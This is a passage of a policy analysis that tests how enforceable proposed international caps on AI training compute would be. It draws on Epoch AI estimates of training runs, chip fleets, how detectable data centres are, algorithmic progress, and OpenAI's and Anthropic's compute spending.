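| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | more than 10^26 | more than 100 | more than 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 34 | 3.4% |
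| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | 15% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | 0.5% |

Some of these estimates are weak. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It inferred the figures for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, assuming that models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute. That assumption can be badly wrong, as DeepSeek's models show. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI relied on Anthropic's remarks about cost, which are consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. But even the low end of that range is 11 times MIRI's cap, and even the high end is only a tenth of the highest cap.

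Grok 3 was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. MIRI's cap would prohibit all of them, while a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow those trained with up to that amount.

It is uncertain whether anyone has passed 10^27 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest run would have doubled from Grok 4's size to 10^27 FLOP by about December 2025, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that opened in September 2025, asks whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

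Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. On the same assumptions as before, those chips could have completed a 10^27 FLOP run in under four months. More than a year and a half later, the largest known run was half that size. By December 2025, even SpaceXAI, probably the smallest of the five leading developers by compute, would have needed 19 days for a 10^27 FLOP run.

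### Which results survive the assumptions?

These times assume that a developer devotes every chip in its fleet to a single run, which no developer does, and achieves 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's time to reach 10^27 FLOP would rise from 6.7 to 11 days. With 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, it would be 13 days. Long runs also lose time to failures, and utilisation tends to be lower in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them.

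The chips are also spread over many sites. In an older analysis, Epoch AI estimated that a network of US data centres could support training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, given enough power and fast enough links between sites. But a developer could exceed any of these caps at a single site. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus alone could have reached 10^24 FLOP in 36 minutes and 10^27 FLOP in 25 days.

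Inference takes up a large part of most fleets. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 research and development took a larger share, but most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. One reason, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that developers test training methods on a smaller scale before they commit to an expensive run. A run using a tenth of OpenAI's fleet would have reached 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half and 10^27 in about 67 days.

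A developer could move chips from inference to training for a large run, but it would have to serve fewer customers while the run lasted. The adjustments for location and inference overlap, because the chips serving customers may be at different sites from those used for training. Multiplying all the reductions together would therefore exaggerate the delay.

Errors in the fleet estimates matter less for the leading developers. OpenAI's fleet, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e, would take 5.4 to 9.4 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. For Google, it matters more whether the estimate counts all the chips the company owns or only those Google DeepMind uses. Google DeepMind's estimated 1.58 million H100e would take 7.4 days, about three times as long as Google's whole fleet. China's smaller fleet would need 16 days instead of 10 if Huawei's 910C chips trained no faster than Nvidia's H20s.

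The table shows the smallest fleet that could finish a run in 180 days, taken here as a practical length. To show which conclusions still hold despite a threefold error, it also gives the fleet size if chips do three times as much work as assumed or only a third as much.

| Size of run | H100e needed for 180 days | If chips do three times the work | If chips do a third of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
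| 10^24 FLOP | 65 | 22 | 195 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 650 | 220 | 1,950 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 65,000 | 22,000 | 195,000 |

All five leading developers had more than 195,000 H100e in December 2025, so each could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 180 days even if its effective compute were a third of what is assumed. China's chips combined could also do this, by either count. OpenAI's effective compute would have to be 27 times lower than assumed for a 10^27 FLOP run to take six months, and about 150 times lower for a 10^24 FLOP run to take a day.

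The finding that almost any national programme could exceed MIRI's cap is equally secure. Even the 758-chip cluster has almost four times as many H100e as it would need in the worst case. Whether that cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in a practical time depends more on the assumptions. It would take 154 days at the assumed speed, but could take 15 months if the real speed were a third of that.

It is also uncertain whether national programmes could reach 10^27 FLOP. The US Department of Energy (about 110,000 H100e), India (50,000), the EU (35,000) and South Korea (26,000) fall between 22,000 and 195,000 H100e, while Britain and Japan fall below that range. Each figure is the total for a whole programme, spread over several machines or suppliers. JUPITER alone would need about 16 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. With the machines now installed, most public programmes probably couldn't complete a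 run of that size in 180 days.

The 16 H100s of MIRI's unmonitored cluster are the closest to changing category at the lower cap. If they did three times as much work, they would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in eight months instead of two years. The two-year estimate assumes 50% utilisation, so raising utilisation to 100% would only cut the time to a year. The rest of the speedup would have to come from chips that train in 4-bit arithmetic. For now, the run is more likely to take longer than two years, since 50% utilisation is already optimistic.

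For most users of a public programme, their allocation matters more than the size of the fleet. The largest grants on Britain's AI Research Resource offered up to 150,000 GPU-hours. A single training run using all of those hours would perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of MIRI's cap. The usual grant of 20,000 GPU-hours would allow a run of about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI agreement would allow either run if the inspectors approved it.

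## Could chips above a low cap be found, and how long would a fixed cap hold?

Inspectors could probably find most sites with 10,000 H100e or more from outside, but the MIRI agreement would require them to find clusters hundreds of times smaller. Even a cap that everyone obeyed would weaken over time, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Estimates of this yearly drop range from threefold to sixtyfold.

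### Compute with a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to a company that owns them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. The figures come from Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025 and are in H100e, although the paper calls them chips. China had about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s and 1.25 million Huawei Ascends, so it had at least 2.75 million physical chips.

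Epoch AI assigned chips to owners by dividing up vendors' sales, not by following the chips to particular buildings, so "traced" overstates what it did. Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that the data do not show which countries the chips are in. An inspector who knew that Microsoft owned 3.5 million H100e would still have to ask Microsoft where they were.

The owners of the other 3.36 million H100e include smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories. Most are probably not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of them and leave about a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

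That bound could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand H100e. If the hyperscalers' combined share of Nvidia's sales were five percentage points higher or lower than Epoch AI assumes, the "other" category would shrink or grow by about 650,000 H100e. That category probably includes some smuggled chips, since Epoch AI's main figure for China leaves them out. A million H100e would be enough for 62,500 clusters at MIRI's limit of 16.

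Researchers can identify the owners of far more chips than they can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten put 15% of the world's AI compute at sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres. Epoch AI put the share at 45% in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The catalogue covers mostly American sites that opened in 2024 or later, so a missing site isn't necessarily hard to find. But Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives a figure of 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, at which a 100-megawatt site could hold about 77,000.

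### What a site looks like from outside

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs bulky cooling equipment. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images mainly by the cooling units around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so several towers beside a building this small would stand out.

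A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 can fit its chips in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In the table, the largest run is calculated assuming 180 days at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Site (H100e) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Largest run in 180 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
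| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, common on mid-sized buildings | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 100 | about 100 kilowatts | Units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 16 | about 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | 2.5 × 10^23 |

Electricity records become less useful at the same sizes. A data centre draws nearly constant power, and a utility can easily notice a constant 10-megawatt load, but it couldn't tell from the load alone whether the customer was training AI, running a smelter or mining cryptocurrency. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check individually. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts.

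The best direct test of the 10-megawatt line is a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A program that found half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. The test is stronger evidence that large sites can be detected than that small ones can't. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than public researchers can.

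Some large data centres are also hard to identify. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Its researchers identified one group of these buildings in Mississippi by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. This method would not work for an unfamiliar design.

All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. A deliberately hidden site would have to be larger before inspectors could expect to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

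A developer needs about 65,000 H100e to reach the higher cap, 10^27 FLOP, in 180 days. A single site that large would be visible from outside unless the developer took trouble to hide it. Reaching MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes only 65 H100e. If outside observation were the only means of enforcement, a developer could complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap, at a site that looked like any mid-sized commercial building.

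### Could anyone enforce a limit of 16?

Sites become reliably visible at about 600 times MIRI's cluster limit. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but thinks somebody might notice a training run on it, which would have to last an unprecedented two years to reach the cap.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would require owners to declare their chips, which inspectors would move into monitored facilities. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards. They would look for undeclared chips using sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, rather than rely on finding small clusters from the air.

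Production is the easiest stage to control because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for chips already in circulation when the agreement began. Any hidden stock would then shrink as chips wore out, because replacements would be hard to get.

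Finding chips sold before the agreement is the weakest part of the plan. Sales records could show who first bought a server with eight H100s, but that buyer might have resold it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that suppliers can help, because a data centre also needs specialised power, cooling and networking equipment. However, a 16-chip cluster needs little of this equipment and perhaps only one or two people to run it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before chip tracking or monitoring of declared sites.

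Some small clusters would probably escape detection, and the damage they could do depends on their size. At the assumed speed, 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's, but 10,000 H100e would need less than two years. An agreement could therefore miss many clusters of 16 and still prevent large runs, provided that hidden clusters weren't used together and 10^24 FLOP remained too little to train a dangerous model.

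### How much a FLOP buys each year

Researchers usually call the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability algorithmic progress, although better data contributes to it as well as better training methods. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a run at a fixed cap becomes equivalent to a larger run with the original methods:

equivalent run = cap × r^years

The most widely cited estimate of r is about 3. Ho and colleagues (2024) obtained it by measuring the fall in pre-training compute across models released between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including gains from post-training. The paper fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently at each point in time.

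Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an estimate between these, with a yearly fall of severalfold and possibly tenfold or more. The table uses sixfold as a middle value. Its last column shows how long it would take for a run at the cap to match a run of Grok 4's size (5 × 10^26 FLOP) that used the methods available when the cap began.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after two years | Time until it is worth 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
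|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 years |

After two years, the highest and lowest rates give results that differ by a factor of 400. At the sixtyfold rate, a training run at the cap would by then be equivalent to one using more than seven times Grok 4's compute, and the cap would have lost most of its purpose before many countries had ratified it.

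Epoch AI considers all of these estimates very uncertain because they rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

The highest rates probably overstate how quickly a cap would weaken. Newer models may do better on tests partly because developers prepared them for those tests, or because they spend more compute when answering. MIRI's estimate also measures how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's published work and train on its model's answers. Under a treaty that stopped all larger runs, they would eventually catch up with the best existing model and have nobody ahead to copy.

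A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that a University of Chicago group's literature review and small experiments found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, researchers limited to 10^24 FLOP would make fewer such advances. They could still refine methods that work at a small scale, and they would start with every technique laboratories had already discovered.

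Chips improve as well. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about 26,000 H100e after two years instead of 10,000. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the site's output would be equivalent to 23 times the original. The owner would need new chips for the hardware gain, which production tracking is meant to prevent them from getting, but could get the algorithmic gain on existing chips by learning the new methods.

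### Training across many sites

Developers normally train a model in one building, where the links between chips are fastest, but newer methods need less communication and make it easier to split a run among distant sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100e each together have the same rated speed as one site with 10,000, but none has the large cooling plant that would reveal the single site.

Dividing a run this way would make it harder to detect, though it would still be illegal under the MIRI agreement. MIRI's April 2026 post, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, examines whether such covert runs could undermine an agreement.

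More sites also mean more landlords, deliveries and employees, any of which could lead to discovery. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten and a 92% chance of finding at least one of fifty. The sites would also have to send each other data over outside networks, while a single cluster's training traffic stays inside its building. Splitting a run across sites is most useful for evading satellites and least useful for evading informants.

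### Lowering the cap

The MIRI agreement lets its members change the thresholds after it takes effect. To keep the permitted capability constant, they would have to divide the cap by r each year. The next table shows what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would become after two years of this. The costs assume that a run at the original cap costs a million dollars and that the price per operation does not change.

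| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after two years (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 16 H100s | Cost of a run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | $110,000 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days | $28,000 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 days | $3,900 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^20 | 5 hours | $280 |

At sixfold progress, the cap would fall below the 7 × 10^22 FLOP that a usual grant on Britain's AI Research Resource allows. At sixteenfold, it would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level that MIRI chose for monitoring so that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident. Many more people could then break the rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as their number grows.

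The cluster limit would have to fall too. If progress were threefold a year, members would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years to ensure that a hidden training run still took two years to reach the cap. If progress were sixfold a year, even one H100 would be too many. A reader of MIRI's post on its thresholds argued that a ban would be impractical to enforce if 10^20 FLOP, about a day of computing on one H100, were enough to build superintelligence, and that any plan should avoid having to enforce a ban under those conditions.

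### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would rather stop the compute requirement from falling, and their agreement's research ban and list of approved techniques are meant to do that. If these restrictions worked perfectly, 10^24 FLOP would yield the same capability in ten years as on the agreement's first day.

Research bans would have to work very well, though not perfectly. To keep a run at the cap from matching today's runs with ten times the compute within ten years, progress would have to slow to a factor of about 1.26 a year. At a factor of three a year, the run would pass that point in just over two years. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, and over 20 years the limit would be a factor of 1.12 a year. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban could slow progress.

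Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so inspectors wouldn't see which techniques they used. If secret research kept improving algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, after about four years a run of that size would match what took 10^24 FLOP at the start. At sixteenfold a year, it would take 20 months. MIRI acknowledges that it is gambling that illicit research will be too slow to make such small runs dangerous.

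Research is also harder to inspect than chips, because it can consist of a few people with an idea and a small computer. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. MIRI adds that research restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may come from better data. If so, a ban on new algorithms would not cover most of the progress, and extending the ban to data would restrict many more people, including some who collect and clean data for purposes other than AI.

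Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. A research ban adds to several of these drawbacks. Governments would have to decide which scientific work is too dangerous and question researchers about it. Some of the work they stopped would have made AI cheaper without making it more dangerous.

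## What do the gaps show about plans to scale?

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, but the final training run for GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, was probably smaller than the one for the earlier GPT-4.5. Having enough chips to exceed a proposed cap within days is therefore weak evidence that a developer plans a training run that large. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and they reserve them years ahead because supply is short.

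### Growth in compute and spending

OpenAI has published more about its growth than the other leading developers. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gives its data-centre capacity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew about 9.5-fold in two years. Computing power grew faster, by about 17-fold according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more work per watt.

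OpenAI spent about $30 million on compute in 2017, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that it expects to spend $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026).

OpenAI's longer-term plans are less definite. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) put the company's commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts, almost 16 times its capacity at the end of that year. Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) gives a target of roughly $600 billion in compute spending through 2030. The two figures may cover different periods and costs, so the lower one doesn't prove that OpenAI has cut its plans. Epoch AI cites an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow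 about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than before.

Anthropic's compute grew faster than OpenAI's in 2025, rising from an estimated 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus lists compute and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

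The hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In May 2026, it was growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expected the world's total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output. The largest sites are growing too. In May 2026, SpaceXAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 alone.

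OpenAI and Anthropic can't outgrow the rest of the industry for long. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as world supply, and continued fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Their growth in 2023–2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much compute either company will have in the 2030s.

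### What developers use the chips for

Most of the evidence on how companies use compute comes from their spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The split was roughly even in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates Anthropic's split from its prospectus.

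| Developer and period | Compute spending | Serving users | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about 26% | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at most 49% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 34% | at least 66% |

Anthropic's serving figures include free users, who account for up to 5% of its compute spending in the first period and 7% in the second. The last column also includes some inference, because Anthropic runs its own model, Claude, for its staff. The two companies moved in opposite directions, so neither represents the industry.

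Most spending on research compute does not go to the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share for those runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

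A training run that uses a small share of a company's compute over a year can also use a large share for a few months. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate that year, it had about 200,000 H100e by mid-2024, so the run may have occupied between a fifth and a half of the fleet. OpenAI has probably concentrated its chips on a single run before, and the low yearly average is not evidence that it couldn't do so again.

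### Three readings of the gap

If a company or government has access to far more chips than a per-run cap would let it use in one run, it could be preparing much larger runs, serving growing demand, or securing chips while they are scarce.

| Evidence | Larger training runs | Growing demand | Scarce supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of final training runs | Grows with the fleet | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |
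| Share of compute serving users | Stays low or falls | Rises | Could go either way |
| Type of chip | Suited to large linked clusters | Increasingly specialised for inference | Whatever suppliers can deliver |
| Contracts | Follow training plans | Follow sales | Signed early, for more than current needs |

**Larger training runs.** OpenAI's compute fleet more than quadrupled in 2025, but the final training run for its flagship model shrank. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to better post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to get much more from post-training in "reasoning models", which work through a problem before they answer. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches an older model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million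 of post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI faced competitive pressure to release something soon. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve.

This is good evidence that training runs don't automatically grow with fleets, but large runs may only have been delayed. Epoch AI thought developers could keep expanding post-training at the recent rate for little more than a year before it took up a large part of the training budget. It expected them to return to larger runs at that point, and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Grok 4's run from 2025 is still the largest known, so public data can't show whether developers have returned to larger runs.

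Anthropic's accounts support this reading better than OpenAI's training history does. The company says customers want more compute than it has, yet it puts about two-thirds of its spending into research, training and internal use. It evidently values better models more than some of the sales it could make today. However, this spending could as easily be for thousands of experiments as for one enormous training run.

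**Growing demand.** Friar argues that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". Annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, almost exactly in proportion to its electrical capacity. But on Epoch AI's estimates, compute measured in H100e grew faster than revenue, so revenue per H100e fell from about $19,000 to about $11,500.

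Even a perfect match between compute and revenue wouldn't show which caused the other. Friar herself describes a cycle in which compute improves the models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 while its compute spending grew less than fourfold, so demand and compute don't have to grow at the same rate.

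OpenAI's hardware is harder to explain by training alone. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes Jalapeño, the company's first in-house chip, which is designed for inference. A company that wanted more compute only for training would have no reason to develop an inference chip. Market conditions also point to demand for inference. Epoch AI found that use of AI models, measured in tokens, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, and that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026.

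OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), also by Friar, states, "The objective is not to build the most infrastructure." She says the company invests on evidence such as user growth, business contracts, how fully it uses its chips, and progress in model capability. The last of these would justify building for research as well as for customers. Friar has an interest in persuading investors that the spending is disciplined, since OpenAI is preparing to go public.

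**Scarce supply.** Both companies say they have to commit to compute purchases early. Anthropic links its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and says that compute bought at short notice usually costs more. Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the chips, more than twice its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

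Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, and the prospectus warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic is now arranging its own data centres, which partners will build and manage.

Anthropic's public prospectus leaves the total of its compute commitments blank, so nobody outside the company knows it. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals to about $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of how much compute Anthropic used.

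Some of the largest obligations are more flexible. Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from early 2027. At full delivery, that deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, more than a third of the $103 billion. Anthropic seems to be hedging, with firm contracts for much of its supply and one large contract it can drop if demand is lower than expected.

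If a compute cap came into force, the firm contracts would give Anthropic a strong reason to find permitted uses for its chips, such as inference.

### Where the data cannot separate the readings

The supply explanation accounts for when companies buy chips, but not for what they will do with them. A developer that plans a huge training run in 2028 and one that expects ten times as many customers by then would both sign contracts now.

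Spending categories don't settle the question either. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Some inference is also part of training, such as when a model generates answers during reinforcement learning or writes training data for a smaller model.

Google's fleet is even weaker evidence of training plans than OpenAI's, because so much of it serves Google's other businesses. For hyperscalers in general, demand from many kinds of users explains more of the gap than any single developer's research does. OpenAI's growth is consistent with a mix of demand, experiments and early buying. That mix could also include preparation for much larger training runs, but the known runs provide little evidence of this so far. Comparing the size and length of each developer's largest run with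 its fleet, year by year, would provide better evidence.

### What national programmes are for

The stated aims of most national programmes are to give researchers and companies access to compute, support domestic services, or reduce dependence on foreign clouds. Few need to train a frontier model to achieve this. The table shows how long each installed fleet would take to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's if every chip worked on it at 50% utilisation. The last column assumes the final run is 9.6% to 22.6% of all the research compute needed, the range Denain and Wu found for companies.

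| Programme | Main users or aims | Final run only | With research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | Scientists; weapons simulation | 53 days | 8–18 months |
| IndiaAI Mission | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies; national models | 4 months | 1.4–3.3 years |
| EuroHPC | Scientists, public bodies and companies | 5.5 months | 2–5 years |
| South Korea | Universities and start-ups; a national model | 7.5 months | 3–6 years |
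| UK AI Research Resource | Research that benefits the UK | 1.5 years | 7–16 years |
| Japan | Researchers and companies in Japan | 1.6 years | 7–17 years |

Only the Department of Energy could plausibly develop a model of that size within a year, and it would have to displace most of its scientific work and train across machines from several chipmakers. A programme that copied what leading companies had already learned might need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu looked for that effect in their data. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs is consistent with it, but Z.ai's share isn't.

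Near-frontier models can take far less compute than the largest training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Britain's machines could repeat that run in less than six days, or in about two months if 90% of their compute went to research. Whether a country could train a frontier model therefore depends heavily on whether it wants to match the largest run or the abilities of a recent model.

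South Korea and India have come closest to saying they will train their own models, and both support teams building national models. India's subsidies could buy 29 million chip-hours by November 2025. If these were all H100-hours in a single training run, the run would reach about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, but several projects share the money. A national model also doesn't have to be a frontier model, and it may be enough for it to work well in Korean or Hindi and run on domestic servers.

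The way programmes allocate chips is consistent with an aim of research access. Britain's usual grant covers about nine chips for three months, which suits many small projects but would be an odd way to prepare for one large run. India's programme has the opposite problem from Anthropic's, with nearly 80% of its chips idle by Rhodium Group's estimate. It bought access to capacity before it had the users to fill it, which makes sense for a government that wants a domestic supply.

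Independence is a less convincing explanation for the plans in the Gulf. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts could repeat Grok 4's training run in roughly 24 to 42 days, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site. Saudi Arabia's Humain has planned sites with xAI and Amazon. These projects may bring the two countries income and influence over where companies build, but foreign companies may still run much of the compute. Even programmes with domestic operators depend on American chip designers.

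A planned European gigafactory with 100,000 B200-class chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 25 days, and so could the Department of Energy's planned Solstice machine. The European Commission had not chosen any gigafactory sites by late 2025, so its plan is weaker evidence of intent than a chip order would be.

### Calls to pace development

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed. Employees of AI companies have also signed an open letter asking governments to pace frontier development.

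Anthropic kept expanding its compute, signing deals with about $245 billion in new minimum payments between the end of June and late October, by Tom's Hardware's count. It began signing purchase commitments and leases for its own data centres around 30 September, less than three weeks after the essay. The prospectus, as quoted by Forlini, says that developing, training and deploying frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It therefore gives both training and serving customers as reasons for the expansion.

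The two positions can be consistent if pacing limits research but not chips. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes pacing of this kind. Governments would set thresholds for when AI systems that automate AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Fist and Khan work at IFP, not at a developer, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides. They want to avoid broad bans on new data centres, which they think a political backlash could produce.

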